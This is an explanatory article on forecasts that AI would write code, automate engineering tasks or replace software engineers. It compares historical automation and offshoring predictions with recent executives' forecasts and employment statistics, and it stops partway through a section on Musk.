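# Forecasts of AI automating software engineering and how they have fared

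## Code written, tasks automated and jobs replaced

Since 2023, company executives, AI researchers and forecasters have given dates by which AI would write most new code, do the work of software engineers, or leave most of them without jobs, while sceptics have predicted that it would do none of these things. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "AI will do 90% of programming" can refer to code, work or employment. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

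### From a request to running software

Software engineering starts with a request, such as an online shop wanting to let customers change the delivery address after they have ordered. An engineer first has to find out exactly what the shop wants, including whether the change should still work once the parcel has left the warehouse and who pays if the new address is abroad. She decides which parts of the existing system to change, writes the code, and runs tests to check that it works and hasn't broken anything else. Then she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase (all of the shop's code), submitted for review. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and merges it, making it part of the codebase. Somebody puts the new version on the shop's servers, watches for faults, and keeps the feature working for years as everything around it changes.

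Writing code is one part of a software developer's job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers also analyse users' needs, plan how the pieces of a system will work together, and maintain and document software. The profile describes writing code as "not their primary responsibility".

Programmers first used AI for the code-writing step of their work. In 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and review one another's changes, released a preview of Copilot, an autocomplete tool that suggested the rest of a line or function as the programmer typed. It used a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The programmer read each suggestion and accepted or ignored it. Chatbots could soon write longer pieces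 of code on request, but a person still had to paste the code into the project, run it and report any errors to the chatbot.

Coding agents, which spread in 2025 and 2026, took over most of that back-and-forth. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little human input. Given the shop's request, an agent can find the code that handles addresses, edit several files, run the tests, use the error messages to correct its mistakes and open the pull request. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes a developer who types a short instruction, walks away and has a finished change in the review queue minutes later.

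Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million GitHub pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply that the total grew from roughly 108 million to up to 275 million, so pull requests that did not start with an agent also increased, from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million. This suggests that agents added to what people submitted rather than displacing it, though the figures are rounded and cover only one platform.

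### Three claims and Amodei's ladder

Code share is the fraction of new code, by lines or characters, that a model produced. Task automation means that AI completes a piece of engineering work without a person doing any part of it, though people still request the work and accept or reject the result. Job replacement means that employers keep fewer engineers because AI does their work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has arranged these claims as a ladder. In March 2025 he had forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he complained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had heard this as a forecast that companies would not need 90% of their engineers. "Those things are worlds apart," he said, and he set out what he called a spectrum:

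1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write 100% of the code.
3. Models do 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks, including compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do 100% of today's engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The first two milestones concern the share of code written by AI, the next two concern task automation, and the last concerns jobs. Amodei called AI writing 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He said that even at the fourth milestone, engineers would not be out of work, because they could move to managing and higher-level things that are not among today's tasks. He expects the fifth milestone to be reached, but gave no date for it in that passage.

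Patel had pressed Amodei with a comparison to compilers, which shows why a high share of AI-written code need not mean much automation. Compilers translate what programmers write into instructions a machine can execute. In that sense they have written all of the world's software for decades, but nobody concludes that they do the engineering. Amodei agreed. In the same interview, he said that AI had reached 90% of the lines of code written at Anthropic, and he estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before.

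Amdahl's law, which Amodei himself mentioned, helps explain the gap between 90% and 20%. It is a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If writing code takes up a fraction *f* of engineers' time, and AI reduces that time to zero, then the uplift (the factor by which AI help speeds up a worker) is 1/(1 − *f*). At *f* = 30% the uplift is about 1.4x, and at 50% it is 2x. An uplift of 4x would require that engineers had been spending three quarters of their time writing code. AI can exceed these limits only by speeding up the other work as well.

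Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gave a second reason in autumn 2025. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, guessed that a 90% code share at Anthropic would mean an uplift below 2x, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce that people generate lots of it. The extra code raises AI's share while adding little to what the company gets done. A reader of the post doubted this, arguing that engineers at good companies answer for the quality of whatever they merge, so 90% of merged code ought to mean something like 4x at least. This is a stronger objection to the idea that the extra code is bad than to the idea that it is fine but nobody would have paid an engineer to write it. An example of the latter is a handsome web page for viewing the results of one experiment.

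### A team of ten

The three measures can differ widely within one office. In an invented example, ten engineers each work 160 hours a month, for a total of 1,600 hours. Before they had an agent, they spent those hours finishing 100 tasks: 40 small ones, such as correcting a mislabelled button, that took 4 hours each, and 60 large ones that took 24 hours each.

Now the agent writes 900 of every 1,000 lines the team merges. It completes the small tasks unaided, apart from the hour an engineer spends on each writing the request and checking the result. It also writes most of the code for the large tasks, but engineers still spend 16 hours on each deciding the requirements, catching mistakes and testing. The same 100 tasks now take engineers 1,000 hours, with 40 hours spent on the 40 small tasks and 960 on the 60 large ones.

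| | Before the agent | With the agent, plenty of work waiting | With the agent, no extra work wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged lines | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks AI completes unaided | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Human hours per 100 tasks | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks finished per month | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Engineers needed | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |

The uplift is 1.6x. The 40% of tasks that the agent finishes alone used to take only 10% of the team's hours, and 480 of the 600 hours saved come from the large tasks, which the agent does not complete. The share of tasks automated can therefore overstate or understate the time saved.

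Whether anyone loses a job depends on how much more software the company wants, which the first two measures leave out. If it has a long list of postponed work, the ten engineers finish 160 tasks a month and all keep their jobs. If it wants no more than before, six or seven engineers using the same AI can do the work.

Real firms show a similar gap between coding gains and final results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study by two Harvard researchers, used records of 300 million work events, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the study compared changes at adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry through fully to software output or employment. With agents,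 the obstacle was review: reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. All the firms came from one engineering analytics company's data, and they chose when to adopt, so the sizes of the effects may not hold elsewhere. The review bottleneck is plausible, though, because agents can greatly increase the number of pull requests without adding people to review them.

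A fall in engineering employment also does not necessarily mean that AI has automated the work. Employers may cut engineers because interest rates have risen, a product has failed, or they expect AI to do work that it cannot yet do. The fall is evidence of job replacement only to the extent that AI caused it.

### What a forecaster has to state

Scoring a forecast about the share of code that AI will write requires knowing whose code it covers, which measure it uses, what counts as AI-written, the date, and the probability. Most public forecasts include only one or two of these details.

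The share of code written by AI differs greatly between companies, so it matters whose code is counted. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026. In a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares the two figures and notes that they cover different work and that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Sonar's figure is lower even though its definition is looser and includes code that AI only helped with. A forecaster who predicts "90% of code" without saying whose code can later choose whichever figure best supports the prediction.

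The choice of measure can matter as much within a single company. Redwood Research estimated in autumn 2025 that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, averaged over the company, but that the share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that an engineer runs once and throws away. Redwood, an outsider, based these estimates on public remarks and private conversations with staff. GitHub's share of pull requests is a different measure, because pull requests can range from a few lines to thousands and the code that reviewers merge may differ from an agent's first draft.

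Spoken forecasts tend not to separate when something will happen from how likely it is. Amodei gave no probability with his "three to six months", so Redwood Research had to infer one. It read the range as a median of about four and a half months, and therefore as roughly a 65% chance within six. For the next milestone, Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, but many people repeated this as if he had said "will".

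A forecast that states a probability can be scored. One common method gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they put on what then happened. Suppose one person gives an event a 65% chance and another gives it 20%. If it does not happen, the first had put 35% on the actual outcome and the second 80%, so the second wins by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If it does happen, the first wins by log₂(0.65/0.20), or about 1.7 bits. One miss is enough to refute a forecaster who called an event certain, but a single miss at 65% is only weak evidence against a forecaster, and it takes a run of them to make strong evidence.

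Forecasts about tasks also need to specify how often the AI has to succeed and on what kind of work. Forecasts about jobs need a baseline, because "90% less demand" could mean less than today or less than there would have been without AI. They also need to specify an occupation, and in the United States that choice can reverse the conclusion.

### Programmers and developers in US statistics

American official statistics treat "computer programmers" and "software developers" as separate occupations, although in everyday speech those terms and "software engineer" mean much the same thing. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* defines programmers as people who write and test code from specifications that developers or others have drawn up. Software developers work out what users need and design the system, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software engineers among them. The Bureau's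 *Computer Programmers* profile says that the duties overlap in some businesses.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 programmers and 1,693,800 developers in 2024, or fourteen developers for every programmer. It projected that by 2034 the number of programmers would fall by 6% and the number of developers would grow by 16%, for combined growth of about 14%. In August 2026 the Bureau lowered its projection for developers to 10% for the decade to 2035, which is still three times the average for all occupations.

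Figures for programmers alone cover a small and shrinking part of the profession. Fortune (2025) reported in March that, according to a Washington Post analysis, the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980, about half the dot-com peak of more than 700,000. The article added that developers are a different occupation. According to Vice's report on the same analysis, programming jobs fell by 27.5% and developer jobs by 0.3%.

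Part of the decline in programmers may be work moving from one category to the other. The Bureau projects the decline partly because it expects repetitive programming to be automated, and partly because it expects some of the more skilled programming to shift to other workers, such as developers. The economist Gad Levanon adds that the number of developers can grow while the number of programmers falls because it takes developers to build and deploy the automating technology.

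Counts of programmers also depend on whether employers or workers report the occupation. Data USA's *Computer programmers* page gives 297,506 programmers for 2024, well over twice the Bureau's number for the same year. The large employer survey that Levanon uses takes occupations from payroll records, whereas household surveys rely on workers' own descriptions. Many people whose employers list them as developers presumably still call themselves programmers. Crane and Soto (2026) avoided the problem in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, by grouping all occupations that involve a lot of programming. They found that employment in this group was still growing, though much more slowly than before ChatGPT. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) reported that developer employment was at a record high.

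The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of 10% growth is also weak evidence that AI will not replace developers, because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the Bureau makes this assumption because it has no data from which to estimate how AI will affect one industry compared with another. If progress is much faster than that, its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results. The Bureau also reports that a government committee is revising the occupational classification for use from 2028, so the official definition of "programmers" could change before a forecast about them in the 2030s can be checked.

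## Forecasts of programmers' decline before language models

Predictions that programming would disappear as an occupation are almost as old as the occupation. Until the 1980s, most of these forecasters expected better tools to do the work, but from about 1990 they more often expected cheaper programmers abroad to do it.

### Tools that would replace programmers

In a 1960 essay on what companies would look like in 1985, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that computers would increasingly program themselves. He therefore thought programmers were far more likely to die out as an occupation than to become a powerful elite inside automated firms, as some people feared. The idea had some basis, because compilers had recently taken over the writing of machine instructions, and people in the field called this "automatic programming".

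The number of programmers grew instead. *Enumerating full-time programmers* put the number in the United States at 180,000 in 1973, well below earlier estimates, and advised educators to consider whether so many programming courses made sense as job training. By 1980 there were more than 300,000 programmers, according to Fortune, and figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Offshoring stole many U.S. programming jobs* (2011) imply about 565,000 in 1990. These counts come from different surveys, but that is unlikely to account for a tripling.

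By the early 1980s, companies were complaining that they could not find enough programmers. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), a trade report, described firms that had responded by installing systems that let office staff run their own queries, produce reports and even build some complete applications. Many of these systems used fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes the result, such as a list of all customers who owe more than $1,000, and the system works out the steps that a programmer would have to spell out in an ordinary language.

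James Martin, a well-known computing consultant, argued for these tools in *Application Development Without Programmers*. Willison (2025), in *Application development without programmers*, quotes the book's preface, which includes a warning that many programmers would instinctively resist the new methods. Martin argued that because computers had become cheaper than people, the number of programmers per computer was falling fast, and most computers would have to run "at least in part without programmers".

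Martin was right that the number of programmers per computer would fall. Very few laptop owners employ a programmer, and office workers now use spreadsheets for jobs that once went to a data-processing department. But the total number of programmers still rose, because the number of computers grew faster than the ratio fell.

The other great hope of the 1980s was computer-aided software engineering (CASE). *Death March author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong* (Rosenblatt, 1997) recounts that early CASE tools let engineers draw diagrams of a system on screen but could not turn them into code. Tools that generated code arrived in the mid to late 1980s, when many programmers were already moving to newer languages that the diagrams did not suit. CASE never really caught on beyond large software companies, defence contractors and industrial giants. The most ambitious researchers hoped to generate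 defect-free code automatically from a formal statement of what users wanted. Rosenblatt dismissed this as impossible because users rarely know what they want, can seldom put it into words, and change their minds during the project. Fred Brooks had made a related argument in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*.

### Yourdon's forecast and his reversal

Edward Yourdon helped invent the structured design methods that CASE tools were meant to support. In his 1992 book *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, he wrote that the American programmer was "about to share the fate of the dodo bird". He expected massive unemployment among programmers, systems analysts and software engineers by the end of the decade. He predicted that foreign competition would cause it, as it had already put American car workers out of work in the 1970s. He explicitly rejected the idea that the cause would be advanced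 computers or users writing their own programs.

According to SEGV's 1999 *Review:Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*, Yourdon's premise was that North American programmers cost more, produced less and wrote worse software than programmers elsewhere. In Rosenblatt's reconstruction of the rest of the argument, if a heavy formal process leaves the design to a few people and reduces programmers to mechanical craftsmen, a company can train craftsmen in India or the Philippines and pay them a small fraction of an American salary.

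Unlike many later forecasters, Yourdon named the occupations, the country, the cause and the date, so his forecast is easy to score, and it failed completely. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an article in Communications of the ACM that borrowed his title, reports considerable shortages of programmers in the late 1990s, partly because companies were repairing old software before the year 2000. Datamation's *American Programmers Still Alive and Kicking* adds that many programming jobs did not require a degree by then.

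Yourdon revisited his claims in a 1996 sequel, *Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*. He admitted he had been wrong to assume programmers could do without good communication skills. He had also come to think that teams were most productive when free to choose their own tools and methods, which weakened the view of programmers as interchangeable craftsmen. Rosenblatt credited him for the admission but thought the assumption about communication had been wrong from the start.

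The dot-com crash revived the subject. Yourdon (October 2003) reported in *What the Wall Street Journal Didn't Say* that journalists and unemployed programmers were calling him about his "dire predictions", and a year later he published another book, *Outsource*. In a review of that book, Bennett (2004) described the 1992 forecast as somewhat early as well as off the mark. The forecast had given a date and missed it, though work did start to move abroad in quantity after 2000.

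### Forrester's 3.3 million jobs

The most widely quoted number in the offshoring debate came from John McCarthy, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester. In November 2002 he estimated that 3.3 million US service jobs and $136 billion in wages would move abroad by 2015. Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* reported that he expected IT to lead the move, and *Offshore Outsourcing* (Vaas, 2003) gave his figure for computer-related jobs as 472,632.

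In May 2004 Forrester raised its estimate of the number of jobs that would move offshore by the end of 2005 from 588,000 to 830,000. Its estimate for 2015 rose only to 3.4 million, and that increase came from new baseline statistics. It estimated that 315,000 jobs had already moved by the end of 2003, less than 1% of jobs in the affected categories. Its analysts had surveyed companies, taken briefings from vendors and visited offshore firms in India four times, so much of their information came from people who were buying or selling offshore services.

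It is hard to say whether Forrester was right, because nobody kept a reliable count of the jobs moved abroad. Brainard and Litan (2005) wrote that "we know surprisingly little" about the number. US and Indian trade statistics also disagreed. The US government recorded $209 million of business and technical services imported from India in 2002, while India recorded $3.4 billion of the corresponding exports in 2002/3, about sixteen times as much.

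Forrester's number was also less alarming than it sounded. It amounted to a little over 2% of a workforce of more than 140 million, spread over thirteen years. The computer-related part equaled about a sixth of all US computer and mathematical jobs in 2000. But the number of jobs that leave doesn't determine how many remain, because companies create new jobs at the same time.

### Blinder's index of offshorability

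Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, set out to estimate how many jobs could move abroad in principle. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100, using the descriptions of tasks and activities in O*NET, the US government's occupational database. He and a research assistant sorted each occupation with up to three questions:

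1. Must the worker be at a specific place in the United States? If so, as with child care, the score was 0 to 25.
2. If not, must the worker be physically close to the rest of the work unit? If not, the score was 76 to 100.
3. If the worker must be close to the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States? If so, the score was 26 to 50, and otherwise 51 to 75.

They then used their judgment to choose an exact score within each range, giving lower scores to jobs that needed more personal contact. Computer programmers scored 100, tied with data entry clerks for the highest score. Systems analysts scored 93, and software engineers 74. Blinder stressed that the scores were only a ranking, so a score of 100 did not mean that a job was certain to move.

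Blinder was open about how subjective his ratings were, and he tested them in two ways. A mechanical index built from five O*NET ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with his own. A human resources professional also scored the jobs independently, and among those that both thought could conceivably move abroad, the rank correlation was 0.38. On whether a job could move at all, Blinder reported a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. But the counts he printed show that the two agreed on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%, when they would have agreed on 52% by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.44.

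Blinder concluded that 22% to 29% of US jobs, depending on the cutoff he used, were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. He said repeatedly that he was not forecasting how many would leave, and that only a fraction would, just as the United States still had some textile and steel workers. He also suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected, which later data could test.

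Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, ran that test for the 414 occupations he could match to census survey data. Over the following decade, the jobs with the highest scores grew no faster or slower than the jobs with the lowest, and the result held across several statistical models. Working from home, however, did rise with Blinder's score. Ozimek concluded that companies had used the technology more to let Americans work remotely than to hire abroad. He worked for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison itself is straightforward.

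Ozimek's analysis has two limits. He compared the growth of exposed jobs with that of other jobs, not with how fast the exposed jobs would have grown without offshoring. If demand for computer work was rising quickly for other reasons, offshoring could have taken many jobs while exposed jobs still grew as fast as others. He also tested only employment, not pay. Blinder had found that in 2004 the most offshorable occupations already paid about 14% less than others with similar education, although the estimate was only just statistically significant.

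### Programmers and developers after 2000

The average over 414 occupations doesn't show what happened to the occupation at the top of the list. The figures for 2000 below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and those for 2004 come from Blinder's paper. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers* reports that the Bureau's 2019 count of developers, which includes software testers, was almost seven times the number of programmers.

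| Year | Programmers | Software engineers or developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 531,000 | 639,000 | 1,170,000 |
| 2004 | 389,000 | 777,000 | 1,166,000 |
| 2019 | about 210,000 | 1,469,000 (with testers) | about 1,680,000 |
| 2024 | 121,000 | 1,694,000 | 1,815,000 |

The later counts use somewhat different definitions, but the direction is clear. The number of programmers fell by more than three quarters, the number of developers more than doubled, and the combined total grew by about 55%. Between 2000 and 2004, programmers lost 142,000 jobs and software engineers gained 137,000.

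The Philadelphia Inquirer blamed offshoring for the fall in the number of programmers. There were 435,000 in 2006, and the newspaper calculated that there would have been at least 700,000 if their number had kept pace with the workforce since 1990. It added that some of the 435,000 were foreign workers on temporary visas. In its critique of Blinder, the Cato Institute's *Offshore Miscalculations* countered that while programmers lost 68,000 jobs between 2002 and 2005, four other computer occupations that Blinder also considered offshorable gained 210,570.

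Offshoring is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In the household survey data in FRED's *Employed full time*, the number of full-time programmers fell by 197,000 during the dot-com crash, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003. Forrester, which did not tend to understate offshoring, expected only 181,000 IT-related jobs of every kind to have moved by the end of 2005, according to Amble (2004), in *US jobs exodus accelerating*. Part of the decline also came from statisticians moving some programmers into other computer occupations, according to *How many programmers are there?*.

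The crash also explains only part of the decline, which continued long after it. Employers reported 394,710 programmers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and 320,100 in the May 2011 edition.

The pessimists were wrong about people who make software as a group, but official forecasts were too optimistic about programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* that the number of programmers would rise from 568,000 to 697,000, but it fell to 435,000. In *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, the bureau then projected a decline of just 3% between 2008 and 2018, but the number had roughly halved by 2019.

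Blinder's ranking held up better than Ozimek's average suggests, since programmers did much worse than software engineers, whom he had scored 26 points lower. Systems analysts fit the ranking less well, because they scored 93 but their number still grew from 463,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in Blinder's 2004 data.

### Frey and Osborne's odds of automation

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne shifted the argument from offshoring back to automation. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the probability of computerisation at 48% for computer programmers, 13% for systems software developers, and 4% for applications developers.

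Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings, and applied it to 702 occupations. The ratings covered things they thought would be difficult for computers, such as originality, persuasion, manual dexterity and caring for others. Two of the nine were among the five ratings that Blinder had used for the mechanical index he distrusted.

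Frey and Osborne, like Blinder, did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, so 48% was not a forecast that half of programmers would lose their jobs. Their numbers ranked the two occupations well, since employment of programmers fell over the next decade and employment of developers grew. The 4% for applications developers looks less accurate as a judgment about technology. Coding agents now write and test much of the code that these developers used to write, though people still do other parts of the job. Writing code turned out to be easier to automate than a list of human strengths such as originality would suggest.

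### Offshoring as a precedent for AI

Sceptics of AI forecasts can reasonably conclude from this history that knowing a job can be done another way does not tell you how many people will be employed to do it. Programmers had the highest possible score on Blinder's index, yet the number of people making software in the United States grew substantially. Estimating job losses directly from the tasks AI can do skips the step at which Yourdon's argument failed.

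But offshoring is a weak guide to what comes next. Its most basic difference from AI is that it moves work from one person to another. Even if every American programming job had gone to Bangalore, human programmers would still have been doing the work. The US figures show that Americans kept their place in a growing world market, but not how many programmers that market would need if machines did much of the work.

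Offshoring could also cut costs only so far, because companies still had to pay the workers abroad. McCarthy told Mahalingam that companies were moving operations abroad to cut costs by up to 50%. Foreign wages tend to rise as more companies hire, and Blinder noted in 2007 that reported shortages of skilled workers in India were already pushing them up. In a hypothetical $100 project with $60 of work that could be done elsewhere, offshoring that work at half price would bring the total down to $70. An AI that did the same work for a tenth of the price would bring it down to $46, and if it later learned to do $80 worth of the work at that rate, the total would fall to $28. Whether companies would respond by employing fewer engineers or ordering more software depends on how strongly demand for software responds to its price.

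AI's abilities are also changing much faster than those of an offshore workforce, which takes years to train. Blinder deliberately assumed normal technological progress without dramatic breakthroughs. The next decade was a fair test of his ranking under those conditions, but language models have since changed them.

Some of the obstacles that protected American programmers are also weaker against AI. Yourdon had underestimated how much programmers need to communicate with the people they work for, which is difficult across languages and time zones. A coding agent can answer in fluent English at any hour, but it still has to deal with customers who do not know what they want.

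The older forecasts about tools are in some ways a closer match to forecasts about AI, because Simon and Martin also predicted that machines would take over programmers' work. The number of programmers rose after both predictions. But fourth-generation languages handled only a narrow range of business queries and reports, and CASE tools needed people to draw the designs first. The record of these forecasts is a good reason to doubt a confident date for the end of programming, but a much more general tool may affect employment differently.

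Offshoring did hurt some American workers. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) compares today's office workers with manufacturing workers in the 2000s, when trade with China and offshoring helped depress factory employment while the wider job market held up. Blinder had given a standard factory job a score of 68, below both software engineers and programmers. Ozimek thought manufacturing had suffered so badly because companies moved it largely to minimise costs, whereas quality matters more in knowledge work, whose product is less of a commodity. If AI makes working code cheap and interchangeable, that distinction will protect programmers less than it did in the years he studied.

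## Executives' forecasts that AI would soon write most code

Since 2024, the best-known forecasts about programming have come from executives at AI companies and at the firms that supply them with chips and computing power. Most predicted how much code AI would write, and some predicted that it would also do engineers' work. Unlike Blinder and Forrester's analysts, who had studied the industry from outside, these executives were building or selling the AI tools.

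### What lab leaders can see

The leaders of AI labs have advantages as forecasters. They use new models before the public does, and they know how much of their company's code those models write, which outsiders learn only if the company tells them. In March 2026, before outsiders had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about the model. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own progress, reports a median answer that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

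Coding also suits the way labs train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Scoring a business plan takes an expert, but a computer can score a program within seconds by running tests on it, so a lab can give a model vast amounts of practice without paying anyone to score the attempts.

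Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said at Davos in January 2026 that coding and mathematics were easier to automate partly because their output can be verified, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei had argued that models were getting close to a high professional level in maths and code. He called their slower progress on more subjective tasks "very much a temporary obstacle".

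One of Anthropic's tests shows how fast models can improve when a computer can check the result. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Yet Anthropic also reported large gaps when Claude had to choose the goals itself, and tests that confirm a program works can't check whether anybody needed it. Automatic checking therefore supports forecasts about how much code AI will write better than it supports forecasts about all of engineers' work.

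Amodei had another reason for expecting outsiders to be surprised. He pointed out that something that doubles every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way there two years before it arrives. Someone who extended the latest six months of growth in a straight line from that point would expect it to take another fifteen years.

But a forecast about the world's code also depends on how quickly banks and hospitals start using the models, which lab leaders can't learn from seeing the models early. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is several times the length of a forecast for the next three to six months.

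### The forecasts and their deadlines

Each forecast below is dated to when the executive first made it, sometimes months before the press reported it. Outcomes are as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecaster | First said | Wording | Deadline | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | February 2024 | "nobody has to program" | None | An aim | No deadline to score |
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | June 2024 | "it's possible that most developers are not coding" | June 2026, "or some amount of time" | Code share | Close at Amazon, by his own account |
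| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | "a sort of mid-level engineer" | "Probably in 2025" | Task automation | Probably missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Code share | Missed for all code, and for merged code at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | 10 March 2025 | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" | March 2026 | Code share | Did not happen, though he said only "may" |
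| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | March 2025 | About 95% of code generated by AI | 2030 | Code share | Open |
| Mark Zuckerberg | April 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts" | April to October 2026 | Code share in Meta's AI research | Deadline passed, result unknown |
| Dario Amodei | 20 January 2026 | "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Task automation | Open until 20 January 2027 |
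| Elon Musk, xAI | 11 February 2026 | "you don't even bother doing coding" | End of 2026 | End of source code | Open for 26 days, very unlikely |
| Elon Musk | June 2026 | "Stockfish-level coding" | End of 2026 | Ability | Open |
| Elon Musk | Later in 2026 | AI better than people at any purely digital task | End of 2027 | Ability | Open |

Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on, was speaking at a summit in Dubai. According to NVIDIA, he was disagreeing with people who urge the young to study computer science. He said that "it is our job" to create technology that nobody has to program, because people could instruct computers in ordinary language. He was describing a goal for the industry, but many people repeated his remark as a prediction that programming was finished.

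Garman made his forecast to staff shortly after taking over Amazon's cloud business. Business Insider obtained a recording and published the story in August 2024, so people often date the forecast to that month. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code* gives the full sentence, in which he said he couldn't "exactly predict where it is". In June 2026, when the forecast's 24 months were up, an interviewer asked him in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* how close Amazon had come. He replied "Close" and added that "we probably didn't exactly hit it".

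He may have been hard on himself. In the same answer he said that most developers at Amazon no longer wrote and fixed lines of Java by hand, roughly as he had predicted, though people still wrote most of some other types of code. He gave no figures, so the public has only his word for this, and Amazon has an interest in the claim because it sells coding agents. He also said that Amazon was a long way from being able to tell an AI to "go write S3", its huge file-storage service, and get a finished product.

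Zuckerberg made his first forecast in January 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer and write code (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic describes junior engineers as people who carry out a task someone else has specified, and more experienced ones as people who take a goal and work out the approach. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies about 26% in November 2025. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and those tasks are harder than much of a mid-level engineer's work, but the 26% figure suggests that Zuckerberg was too early.

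Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* has a title much broader than Zuckerberg's second forecast. He was describing coding and research agents for improving Llama, Meta's family of AI models, and guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", not counting autocomplete. Scoring the forecast therefore requires AI's share of that research code rather than its share across the company.

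Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the forecast with the longest horizon. He told the podcast 20VC (2025) that AI would generate about 95% of code within five years, but stressed that this would not mean AI was doing the software engineer's job. His forecast implies a slower rise in AI's share of code than Amodei's does, and it can't be fairly scored until 2030.

### Musk's forecast and its second life

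At a staff meeting at his company xAI in February 2026, Musk said that traditional coding might be dead by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to 11 February and notes that he made it public on X. NDTV reported in June that Musk "has come out and said" this, but the words it quoted are in the transcript of the February meeting, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026).

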